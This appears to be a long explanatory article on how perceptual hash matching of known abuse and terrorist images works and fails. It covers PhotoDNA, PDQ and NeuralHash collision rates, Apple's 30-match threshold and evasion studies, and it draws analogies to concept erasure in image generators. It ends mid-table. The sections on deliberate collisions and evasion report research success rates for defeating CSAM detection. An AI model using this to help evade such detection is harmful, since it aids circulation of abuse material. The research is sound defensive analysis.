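# What evasion of perceptual hash matching teaches about erasing concepts from generative models

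## Matching known images and erasing concepts from a model

Perceptual hash matching finds copies of images that someone has already identified as illegal or harmful. Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. Online platforms have relied on hash matching since 2009, mainly against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most of the research on concept erasure dates from 2023 or later, after text-to-image generators had come into wide use.

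Platforms use hash matching to stop existing images from circulating again, and developers erase concepts from generative models to stop new images from being made. Both defences have to withstand people who try to get around them, but hash matching has the longer record. People have practised evasion, which means altering a listed image so that it looks the same but no longer matches, for as long as platforms have kept lists. How far the lessons of evasion apply to attempts to recover an erased concept from a generator depends a good deal on how each defence works.

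### From exact fingerprints to approximate ones

A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed procedure, the hash function, computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. With a cryptographic hash function, even the smallest change to the file scrambles the whole hash. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) demonstrates this with its own title. MD5, an old hash function that is no longer considered secure but is still used to check files, turns the title into 32 characters beginning 7b2cc72c. Changing the first letter from "A" to "a" gives a hash that begins 6df033f2 and is just as different in the remaining characters. Engineers call this the avalanche effect. Similarly, changing one pixel in a photograph of twelve million pixels produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one.

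This makes an exact match very strong evidence that two files are identical. It also makes the method brittle, because any resizing or recompression as a copy spreads online changes its cryptographic hash, so it no longer matches the original.

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image, designed so that images that look alike have similar fingerprints. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains the idea with a deliberately simple method that turns the image grey, lays a grid over it, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Ofcom uses twenty-five squares, but eight are enough for this invented example, in which the brightness of each square runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

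| Picture | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Hash | Distance from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle against a wall | 210, 180, 90, 200, 140, 60, 70, 130 | 135 | 11011000 | 0 |
| The same photo, saved again at lower quality | 209, 181, 92, 199, 134, 61, 72, 132 | 135 | 11010000 | 1 |
| Teapot on a table | 80, 95, 190, 175, 100, 210, 185, 85 | 140 | 00110110 | 6 |

Saving the bicycle photo again changed every square slightly, and the fifth square fell from just above the average to just below it, so one digit flipped. The last column gives the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two hashes differ. The matching threshold is the largest distance at which a system still declares a match. With a threshold of 2, the second bicycle matches the first and the teapot does not. A threshold of 0 would miss the second bicycle, and a threshold of 6 would wrongly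 match the teapot. In symbols, a platform with a list of hashes $D$ and a threshold $\tau$ flags an upload $s$ if some $h$ in $D$ satisfies $d(H(s), h) \le \tau$, where $H$ is the hash function and $d$ is the distance.

Eight digits are far too few for real use. They allow only 256 hashes, and 37 of those lie within distance 2 of any given hash (the hash itself, 8 at distance 1, and 28 at distance 2). If pictures were spread evenly over the possible hashes, about one unrelated picture in seven would match the bicycle.

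Longer hashes help, but they still need a threshold for deciding what counts as a match. Farid computed a somewhat better teaching hash for ten versions of a photograph of a welder, from the untouched original to heavily distorted copies. The most distorted copy was at a distance of 0.52 from the original, and the nearer of two unrelated pictures was at 0.60. Any threshold between those figures sorts all twelve pictures correctly. The gap is narrow, and a platform with billions of uploads has no guarantee that one exists.

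### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, and began using it in 2009 on its Bing search engine and cloud storage. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) explains that PhotoDNA makes a picture black-and-white, divides it into squares and quantifies the shading. Microsoft has not published the full design, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together an outline from public information. In his outline, the hash consists of 144 numbers between 0 and 255, which record how brightness changes within 36 overlapping blocks. The usual way to compare two of these hashes is to measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them instead of counting the digits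 that differ. Steinebach knew of no official threshold for a match.

The lists come from specialist bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM from American companies, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, whose list held 300,000 PhotoDNA hashes in 2018. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, vetted companies can use a free cloud version of PhotoDNA, but only for child exploitation images.

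Facebook, now Meta, developed PDQ and published its code in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, described it as one of the tools the company uses on its own platforms to find material such as child exploitation, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence. They hoped that smaller firms and non-profits would adopt it. PDQ treats a picture as a mixture of light-and-dark waves and reduces the mixture to 256 binary digits, which a platform compares by Hamming distance, as in the toy example. It also gives each picture a quality score, because nearly featureless images are the most likely to match something by accident. Facebook shares hashes of terrorist material with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body it founded with Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube.

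NeuralHash, which Apple announced in August 2021, uses a neural network to compute the hash. Its aim is stricter than that of the other two. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photograph and its black-and-white version with the same hash, so a match means that two hashes are identical, not just close. Apple planned to check photos on the phone before they were uploaded to iCloud, but dropped the plan before launch. The list would have held only entries that at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently. The "threshold" of 30 that Apple (2021) proposed in its security review is a number of matching photos per account, not a distance between hashes.

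None of these functions recognises what a picture shows. Microsoft states on its product page that PhotoDNA cannot identify a person or an object. Ofcom gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

### How a generator makes a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description, the prompt, by removing noise. The explanation below is standard, and *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents it with the equations.

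During training, a program takes an ordinary image and spoils it gradually, mixing in a little random speckle at each of many steps until only speckle remains. One step looks like this:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the image before the step, $x_t$ is the image after it, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\beta_t$ is a small number that sets how much noise is added. A neural network, called the denoising network, receives the noisy image and estimates the noise in it. Training compares this estimate with the noise that the program added and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After training on a very large number of examples at every noise level, the network and the program can turn pure noise into a picture. The network estimates what to remove, the program subtracts some of that, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture is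 left.

The network's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. What the model has learned about sunflowers, or about how Van Gogh painted them, is spread across these weights rather than stored as pictures that could be deleted.

A second network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning. Many generators use an encoder called CLIP and leave it unchanged while the rest of the model trains. At each step, the denoising network uses these numbers through cross-attention, a mechanism that weights the words of the prompt differently for each region of the unfinished image. For "a red bicycle against a white wall", it can give more weight to "red" and "bicycle" where the frame is forming, and to "white" and "wall" in the background. To save computation, systems such as Stable Diffusion run these steps on a compressed version of the image and expand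 it to full size at the end.

So the model generates an image from a prompt instead of looking one up. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different bicycle, usually one that no one has seen before.

### Listed images and unwanted concepts

A list of hashes is little help against a generator because matching recognises only listed images. A new photograph of a scene in a listed image, taken a minute later from the other side of the room, has no entry in the list. Steinebach names this inability to catch new material as a basic limit of the method. Erasure aims to prevent images that do not yet exist. *VisualErase* (2026) defines the goal as removing a designated concept from a trained model while preserving its ability to generate everything else.

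"Concept" is used loosely here. Xie and colleagues' examples include the Eiffel Tower, the style of *Starry Night* and "freedom". In one of their demonstrations, a model with "car" erased no longer drew recognisable cars on request but still handled unrelated prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes erasure as an alternative to external filtering, which puts a separate check around the model. Erasure changes the generator itself, in most methods by changing some of its weights. A developer could also try to keep the concept out of the training data, which is called concept filtering, but it is hard to find every instance in a collection the size of the web.

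Erasing a concept is also harder to check than matching known images. A hash list has a finite number of entries, and people with the legal right to see the originals can examine each one. Farid reports that at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, independent experts verify every item three times before it goes on the list. Nobody can examine every possible picture of a car, and it isn't obvious whether a toy car or a rusted chassis in a field should count as one. Even after deciding what counts, a developer can only test a sample of prompts, and a prompt outside that sample might still produce a car.

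### Errors, adversaries and access

Matching can fail in two directions. A false positive is a match where there should be none, such as the teapot that passes for a bicycle. A false negative is a copy of a listed image that the system misses. The costs differ. With CSAM, as Steinebach points out, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion of a grave crime, and a false negative leaves the material in circulation. For a given hash function the threshold trades one error for the other: raise it, and the system catches more altered copies along with more teapots. (Steinebach himself calls a strict setting "high", the reverse of the usage here.)

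Scale makes the trade-off harsher. Farid considers even one false match in 10,000 comparisons untenable on a large platform. At a billion uploads a day, a false alarm on one upload in 10,000 would wrongly flag 100,000 pictures daily, and a person would have to review each one.

The same terms apply loosely to erasure. If a model still draws cars after its developer has tried to erase them, that is a false negative. If it can no longer draw lorries and tractors either, that is a kind of false positive, and users who wanted tractors are worse off. A platform can move its threshold without changing the hash function or the list, but a developer who has erased too much or too little by changing the weights has to change them again.

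Error rates also depend on who alters the image. Steinebach distinguishes robustness to the changes made by normal processing from security against a person who deliberately targets the method. A careless user shrinks a photo to fit into a message without knowing that a hash exists, while a motivated adversary knows or guesses that a check is in place and looks for a case in which it fails. A low false-negative rate on ordinary copies is therefore weak evidence about adversaries, because it averages over changes that were not chosen to evade the check.

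In practice, the two kinds of user appear together. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload, but many variants got through. Farid quotes Facebook's explanation that a core group kept re-uploading versions edited to defeat detection, while a much broader set of people shared the video in ways that "unintentionally made it harder to match copies". Adversaries also vary in skill. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of ways to establish where an image came from, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) treat fingerprints as useful against hobbyists but expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat even the best current versions.

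Much also depends on the adversary's access to the system. With black-box access, a person can only submit inputs and observe results, for instance by uploading a picture and seeing whether it stays up. With white-box access, the person can inspect and change the system itself. Many of the attacks on perceptual hashes that Ofcom reviewed require a copy of the hash function, or at least one hash or image from the list, which is a reason to keep the function and the list secret. But Ofcom also acknowledges that outside scrutiny, which secrecy limits, could help to reduce errors and make the public more willing to accept the checks. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA selectively, while PDQ is open to everyone.

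Image generators differ in the same way. A company that runs its model on its own servers gives the public black-box access, so users submit prompts and receive images. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access. Ofcom notes that when a hash function runs on a platform's server, the operator can often detect an attack in progress and respond. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their own copies or recall those copies.

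## False matches between different images

Two pictures that look nothing alike can have the same perceptual hash, or hashes close enough to match. People can create these collisions deliberately, but they also occur naturally between photographs that nobody altered to produce a match. Any platform that checks enough uploads will encounter some natural collisions.

### A test on 200,000 faces

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They chose faces because CSAM often includes them and because people keep many photographs of faces on their phones. Using only black-box access, they compared every photograph with every other, about 20 billion pairs in total. When a function matched two photographs, they looked at both to judge whether the match was correct,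 and they counted unclear cases as correct.

They also found at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in the collection and counted how many failed to match. They repeated the NeuralHash test on blurred copies of the faces.

| Photographs | Function | False matches | First one after about | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, unblurred | NeuralHash | 12 | 70,000 photos | 64.7% |
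| Faces, light blur | NeuralHash | 12 | 38,000 | 65.9% |
| Faces, blur on the face only | NeuralHash | 6 | 70,000 | 77.3% |
| Faces, medium blur | NeuralHash | 126 | 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Faces, heavy blur | NeuralHash | 270 | 3,100 | 47.3% |
| Faces, unblurred | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 131,000 | 24.1% |
| Faces, unblurred | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 25,000 | 17.8% |

On an equally large set of pictures without people, neither function produced a single false match.

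Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no official PhotoDNA threshold, so they used a range of distances that earlier studies had recommended. By their account, Steinebach's 2023 analysis had found no false match below a distance of 200, but they found one at 144.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions. Microsoft entered discussions with the researchers, who state that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. Apple dropped its iCloud plan but kept NeuralHash on its devices, and replaced it with a new version around the end of 2023 without explanation. The new version also gave 12 false matches on unblurred faces, and it did worse than the old one on every blurred set, with more than 1,000 false matches under heavy blur.

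The miss rates need more caution than the false matches. NeuralHash's reported miss rates are slightly lower than the paper's counts imply. It recognised 1,559 of the 4,629 duplicates among unblurred faces, so it missed 66.3%. The researchers counted only identical hashes as a NeuralHash match, and a looser rule would have caught more duplicates but also produced more false matches. Their "duplicates" also include separate shots in a very close pose, which a function built to recognise copies can reasonably treat as different pictures. If many of the 4,629 are separate shots, the table overstates how many real copies would be missed. Steinebach found PhotoDNA resilient to ordinary processing such as lossy compression, though weak against cropping, which is consistent with a much lower miss rate on plain copies.

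### Effective hash length

NeuralHash produces 96-bit hashes. If it spread pictures evenly over all possible hashes, we would expect the first false match after about $2^{48}$ photographs, or 280 trillion, but it came after 70,000.

Part of the reason is that some digits are lopsided. If a digit is 1 in a share $p_i$ of pictures, two pictures agree on it by chance with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. That is 0.5 for a balanced digit and 0.68 for one that is 1 four times out of five. If the digits are independent of one another, the chance that two hashes agree throughout is the product:

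$$P(\text{match}) = \prod_{i=1}^{96}\left(p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right)$$

On pictures without people, each of the 96 digits was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, which is about what chance allows. On unblurred faces, 30 digits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred faces, 61 did. But these uneven digits explain only a little of the false matching. By the formula, they reduce the number of unblurred face photographs expected before the first false match to about 12 trillion, which is still far more than 70,000.

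Knowing one digit of a portrait's hash also helps predict some of the others, because portraits have a common layout, with a roughly oval shape near the middle and hair above it. Among unblurred faces, 14% of all pairs of digits agreed clearly more or clearly less often than half the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel combine both effects into an effective hash length, the number of balanced, independent digits that would produce false matches as often as the real hash does. If two different pictures match with probability $p$, the effective length is $-\log_2 p$. A loose threshold also shortens it. With a threshold of 2, the eight-digit hash in the bicycle example has an effective length of only 2.8 digits, because 37 of the 256 possible hashes count as a match. On unblurred faces, NeuralHash's 96-digit hash has an effective length of 30.7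 digits. PhotoDNA's hash takes up 1,152 binary digits, but its effective length is 34.2 digits at threshold 150 and 29.2 at threshold 175.

These lengths hold only for faces. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a blog post from a computer-vision company, describes a search through 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection. The search found two natural collisions between different things. A nail matched a ski, and a hatchet matched a nematode worm. These collisions are five years older than the natural NeuralHash collisions that the 2026 paper calls the first. Two matches in about a trillion pairs give an effective length of 39 digits. Roboflow wrote two trillion because it counted each pair twice.

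At that rate, a test on 200,000 pictures of objects would have about a one in 25 chance of finding a false match. The clean result on pictures without people is therefore unsurprising and does not show that NeuralHash is safe on objects, though it does look about 300 times safer on objects than on faces. A developer who tests an erased model on a convenient sample of prompts runs a similar risk, since the sample may leave out the cases where the erasure method does badly.

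### One error in 50 billion

The best-known figure for PhotoDNA, one error in 50 billion, began as a requirement. In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed that a suitable technology must wrongly classify no more than one image in 50 billion and correctly classify at least 99%. An interviewer on SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) suggested to Farid that such terms were "set up to fail". Farid agreed and said that any one of them would have been impossible then and even in 2021. He was referring to the problem the companies had first set themselves, which he considered the wrong one, so the remark does not retract anything about PhotoDNA.

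Farid's testimony to the US Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), later presented the number as a result. It gave PhotoDNA "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion", without stating a method or a unit. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) still puts the rate of false positives at "as low as 1 in 50 billion for some tools". The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) has given a different figure for PhotoDNA, 1 in 10 billion.

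Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both functions fail the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but they compare rates with different units. The claimed rate of 1 in 50 billion is per comparison. Their false positive rates, which range from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10, are the share of photographs in a collection that falsely match at least one other, and that share grows with the collection. For PhotoDNA at threshold 150, they estimate 0.005% in a collection of a million and 0.51% in a collection of 100 million. That is about one false match in 20 billion pairs, only two and a half times the claimed rate.

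A single false match also gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were one in 50 billion comparisons, a test of this size would still find at least one false match about a third of the time. The usual 95% interval around a single event runs from one in 3.5 billion to nearly one in 800 billion. The 32 false matches at threshold 175 come to about one in 600 million, a rate that luck cannot explain. If the claim is about comparisons, the results are consistent with it at one threshold and contradict it at the other, and outsiders do not know which threshold is closer to the one Microsoft uses.

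PhotoDNA's figure is probably an error rate per image, though, not per comparison. The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image". In the testimony, Farid contrasts the figure with the 91% accuracy of a Facebook system that told pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana, and argues that such a system could not cope with a billion uploads a day. That accuracy is measured per image, so the contrast makes sense only if PhotoDNA's figure is too.

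The two readings differ greatly because a platform compares each upload with its whole list. If $p$ is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the list has $L$ entries, the chance for one upload is roughly $L \times p$. With a million entries, a rate of one false match in 20 billion comparisons becomes one in 20,000 uploads. At a billion uploads a day, that is 50,000 false matches daily. If one in 50 billion is instead the rate per upload, the same platform would see one false match every 50 days. With a million entries, PhotoDNA could then produce a false match in only one of every 50 quadrillion comparisons.

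By that standard, even one false match in 20 billion pairs would be extremely unlikely. The single match is therefore strong evidence against the reading that Farid's words support, at least for portraits at threshold 150, though it is weak evidence against the milder reading. A platform cannot use it to predict its own rate of false matches. The celebrity collection consists mostly of frontal portraits, and more than 70% of the people in it are white. The researchers asked organisations that hold CSAM about a test on real material but had received no positive answer when they submitted the paper. They accept that error rates on such material may be somewhat lower.

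### Thirty matches per account

Apple promised in 2021 that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. It had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. To set the per-account figure, it assumed a much higher rate, one in a million photographs, and a photo library larger than any that existed. Under these assumptions, it calculated that an account should need 30 matches before anyone could look at the matching pictures.

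Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, a commentary from a privacy research group, points out that the three false matches mean little without the size of the list, which Apple did not disclose, or a description of the photographs. Later tests support this. With a list of a million entries, 100 million photographs would produce about 200 false matches at Roboflow's rate for objects and about 57,000 at the rate for unblurred faces.

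That last rate comes to roughly 6 false matches in 10,000 photographs, almost 600 times what Apple called its worst case. Take an account with 10,000 photographs, all of them portraits like those in the test. The owner can expect 6 false matches. If each arises independently of the rest, the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that happen separately, and the chance of reaching 30 is

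$$P(X \ge 30) = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} e^{-6}\,\frac{6^k}{k!} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-12}$$

or 2.6 in a trillion. The threshold very nearly keeps Apple's promise even at this error rate. Apple's own assumptions lead to almost the same sum, because one false match per million photographs gives an expected number close to 6 in a library of 5.8 million. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, an analysis on a technical blog, calls the procedure fairly reasonable as long as no adversary is involved.

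The result depends on the photographs being independent, and those in a family's library are not. Parents take many pictures of the same child in the same chair, often several within a few seconds. If one of those pictures happens to match a listed hash, the next has nearly the same hash and may well match too. The celebrity test shows similar clustering even between different people. In the set with medium blur, eight hashes were each shared by three different-looking photographs, and four hashes were each shared by four. If the false matches had occurred at random at the same overall rate, only about one such set in seventeen would contain any group of three.

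The table shows how much this matters. The group sizes are invented, and all rows use the rate for unblurred faces and a list of a million.

| Photographs in the account | Expected false matches | How they arrive | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | One at a time | 2.6 in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 6 | In groups of 5 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 | In groups of 10 | 23 in 1,000 |
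| 20,000 | 12 | One at a time | 9 in a million |
| 50,000 | 30 | One at a time | About 1 in 2 |

If photographs come in bursts of ten, three bursts that match falsely are enough. A system could reduce this risk by counting near-identical photographs once. Most libraries also contain many photographs of meals, receipts and landscapes, which rarely match anything, so 6 is a high estimate for 10,000 photographs. But multiplying probabilities as if each photograph were independent gives far too much confidence when the same few faces appear repeatedly in a library.

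### Deliberate collisions

Deliberate collisions appeared within weeks of Apple's announcement in August 2021. Researchers extracted the NeuralHash network from Apple's operating system, which gave them white-box access. Roboflow reported at the time that others quickly produced different-looking images with identical hashes. In 2022 Lukas Struppek and colleagues showed that changes too slight to notice could give one image the hash of another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe such collisions as easy to make for current designs, given white-box access.

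This raises the risk of framing someone, because an innocent-looking picture that matches a listed hash could make its recipient look like a collector of CSAM. An attacker would also need to know a hash on the list, and Apple planned to keep its copy encrypted. The threshold of 30 matches offers little protection against deliberate matches because it is designed for accidental ones. Sending many of these pictures could also overwhelm the people who review matches, even if the reviewers clear every one.

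To catch false matches, Apple planned to have its servers compute a second, independent perceptual hash from a small version of each matching picture before any person saw it. Educated Guesswork adds that this second hash must stay secret, or an attacker could try to make a picture that matches both. Because the second hash runs only on servers, Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone. It should also reduce natural collisions, but it will help less if both hashes fail on the same pictures, and portraits that produce false matches with one may well do so with the other.

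### Review and appeal

Apple planned for a person to look at pictures that also matched the second hash before it disabled an account or reported anyone. A reviewer who sees a ski rather than illegal material will dismiss the match, whether it was natural or deliberate. But review lets a stranger see private pictures, and if a platform acts before the review, the owner may lose access to the account in the meantime.

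Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) describes how the company checks its matches. People audit daily samples, an alert system flags high-volume clusters, and senders can appeal. In 2024 Meta acted on about 1.5 million items in private messages involving users in the European Union. Users appealed over 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800, which it reports as an error rate of 0.12%. The European Commission lists a rate of 0.32% for 2023, when Meta restored 11,600 of 3.6 million items.

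Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel regard these percentages as consistent with their own estimates for PhotoDNA, which include 0.16% for a million photographs at threshold 175. The resemblance is accidental, because Meta divides by the number of items it acted on, while the estimate divides by the number of photographs in a collection. Meta has not disclosed how many items it scanned, so outsiders cannot calculate its error rate per upload. Meta's figure also excludes errors that nobody appealed, and only about one item in twenty led to an appeal.

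Other companies' figures in the European Commission's report allow a rough check. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. If one item in 20,000 matched falsely, as estimated for threshold 150 and a list of a million, that volume would have produced 480,000 false matches, about eighteen for every item identified as CSAM. Microsoft did not have enough data to calculate an error rate, but Google has people review what its hash matching flags, and in 2024 they rejected 10 of 1,834 items. The companies may use different lists and settings, but Google's ratio would be hard to explain if hash matching produced false matches as often on everyday uploads as on celebrity portraits.

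## Altered copies that no longer match

Evasion is altering a copy of a picture so that the system fails to match it. A collision is the opposite error, in which the system flags a picture it should ignore. Collisions can happen by chance, but evasion is always deliberate, so its success rate depends on what the person attempting it knows, how often they can try, and how much damage to the picture they will accept.

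### Evasion and ordinary editing

Suppose a platform holds a list of hashes $D$ and declares a match up to a distance $\tau$. An altered copy $x'$ of a listed image $x$ evades the check if a person would still take it for $x$ and

$$d(H(x'), h) > \tau \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } D$$

The condition covers the whole list because a copy that has moved away from its own entry can land near another one.

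Researchers cannot show every altered copy to a person, so they measure the visible change numerically. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) uses the typical change per pixel (the root mean square), with brightness running from 0 to 1. A value of 0.10 is a tenth of that range, or about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Ordinary editing can also break a match. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, made routine edits to 1,000 photographs and counted how many hashes changed in at least 30% of their digits. No PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash hash changed that much after compression or resizing, but nearly all did after rotation by a random angle. Steinebach notes that remedies for cropping and rotation exist but make the hashes more complicated.

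Nobody chose these edits to defeat a hash, whereas an evader searches for a change that barely alters a particular picture but changes its hash a lot.

### A boundary near every listed image

Jain and colleagues outline why perceptual hashes may be inherently open to evasion. The hash has to change gradually as the picture changes so that a recompressed copy still matches, but the threshold has to be tight enough to exclude unrelated pictures. Every listed image should therefore have a boundary nearby where the match stops, and a small, well-chosen change can cross it.

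If the photograph of the bicycle fades slowly into the photograph of the teapot, the first frame matches the bicycle's hash and the last does not, so the match must stop somewhere in between. Every system that does not match everything has such a boundary. But we can't tell from this where the boundary is. It could be halfway to the teapot, where nobody would mistake the picture for the original.

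Gradual change in the hash even helps the defender. If the hash changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the picture, nobody can evade the check with a change smaller than $\tau / K$. A hash that changes more slowly moves the boundary further from the listed image, but if it changes too slowly, pictures that should not match, such as the teapot, will match too. The boundary must lie somewhere before the nearest picture that should not match, but we have to measure whether it is close to the listed image.

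Jain and colleagues measured how much a picture must change to evade a variant of pHash, an open hash related to PDQ. They proved that in the hash's central step, which works on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the picture must change by at least as much as the hash does. At 1.6, their largest threshold for this variant, the minimum change is $1.6/32 = 0.05$ per pixel, or about 13 brightness levels. In their tests, the changes that evaded the full hash ranged from 0.050 to 0.082 per pixel, so every picture they tried was near the boundary for this hash, at a distance close to the theoretical minimum.

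In cryptography, a property-preserving hash is a short code from which a separate procedure can work out whether two inputs lie within a set distance of each other. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) presents one for Hamming distance that withstands an adversary who chooses both inputs after seeing the function. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) extends the idea to the sum of all pixel differences. With this second hash, two pictures within the set distance always match, so even an adversary who has studied the function has to change a picture by more than that distance to avoid a match.

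Their hash is long, needing about $t \log_2 n$ bits for a picture of $n$ pixels and a tolerated total change of $t$. For a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which takes up 6,272 bits, the hash becomes longer than the picture once $t$ exceeds about 650, an average of less than one brightness level per pixel. Fleischhacker and colleagues proved a lower bound on length for their own problem and came close to it, so better engineering is unlikely to shorten the hash much. Comparing hashes can also be slow. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, Asghar and colleagues split the work into 1,000 blocks. At a tolerance of 1%, comparing one pair takes about 13 seconds if the blocks run one after another, though they can run in parallel.

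Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change almost every value in it and leave it looking the same, while a few strokes can turn one handwritten digit into another. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, showed that image classifiers trained to ignore small pixel changes became more likely to ignore changes that altered what the picture showed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) formally analyses this error and the opposite one, reacting to changes that leave the content the same, and suggests that training on deliberately varied examples may reduce both. The trade-off is therefore a strong tendency in systems built around pixel distance, but a better measure of likeness may still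 exist.

### How tight the threshold has to be

The other premise, that the threshold must stay tight, held up well for the hashes Jain and colleagues tested. They compared a list of 100,000 pictures with 500,000 that were not on it, and scaled the results to the 4.5 billion pictures WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017. The last column gives the share of pictures that still evaded matching at the highest threshold when changed by no more than 0.10 per pixel.

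| Hash | Wrong flags per day, lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold | Evaded at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion | 73.4% |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion | 83.5% |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million | 95.3% |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion | 86.8% |

Raising PDQ's threshold from 70 of its 256 bits to 90 increases false matches more than a thousandfold, yet nearly three-quarters of the pictures can still be altered to evade detection. A very loose threshold can catch most altered copies, but only because it flags most pictures. With a list of 500,000 entries and pHash's highest threshold, 3.4% of altered copies escaped detection, because almost any picture was close enough to some entry to match.

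With PhotoDNA, too, a threshold loose enough to recognise ordinary crops can produce false matches. In Steinebach's test on pictures 400 pixels long, PhotoDNA needed a threshold between 225 and 250 to recognise copies that had lost nine rows. In a separate study, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 32 false matches among celebrity portraits at a lower threshold of 175.

Longer hashes weaken this premise because they separate unrelated pictures better, which allows a wider threshold. Jain and colleagues agree but warn that a longer hash also carries more information about the picture. A second, independent check on each match, like the one Apple planned, also allows a somewhat wider threshold.

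Other simple remedies did poorly. A platform could add the hashes of altered copies to its list, but when the researchers altered each of 100 pictures in 50 ways, the resulting hashes differed from one another by about the matching threshold. Each added hash would match few other altered copies and would create more false matches. Requiring several matches per account did not help either. The researchers modelled two users who each send 1,000 pictures, one including 100 altered copies of listed images and the other none. The two were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the system flagged altered copies hardly more often than innocent pictures.

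Neural networks do not obviously solve this problem. *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust*, a blog post from Imperial College London, reports that a leading neural hash for recognising edited copies was also open to evasion. At the three thresholds tested, the hash would have wrongly flagged about 45 million, 450 million and 900 million pictures a day.

### Why two studies disagree

Jain and colleagues reported that, with black-box access, they could evade perceptual hash matching more than 99.9% of the time. They tested ten rounds of 1,000 pictures each against PDQ, three other common hashes and the pHash variant, and the attack failed on only one picture, in one round and on one hash. Madden and colleagues also used black-box access, but concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash show "notable robustness" and that earlier critics had ignored realistic constraints.

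Madden and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture and a change of less than 0.10 per pixel. They counted an attempt as a success only if at least 30% of the hash's digits changed. The table shows their best result on 100 pictures, including results for looser definitions of success.

| Hash | 10% of digits changed | 20% changed | 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
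| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |

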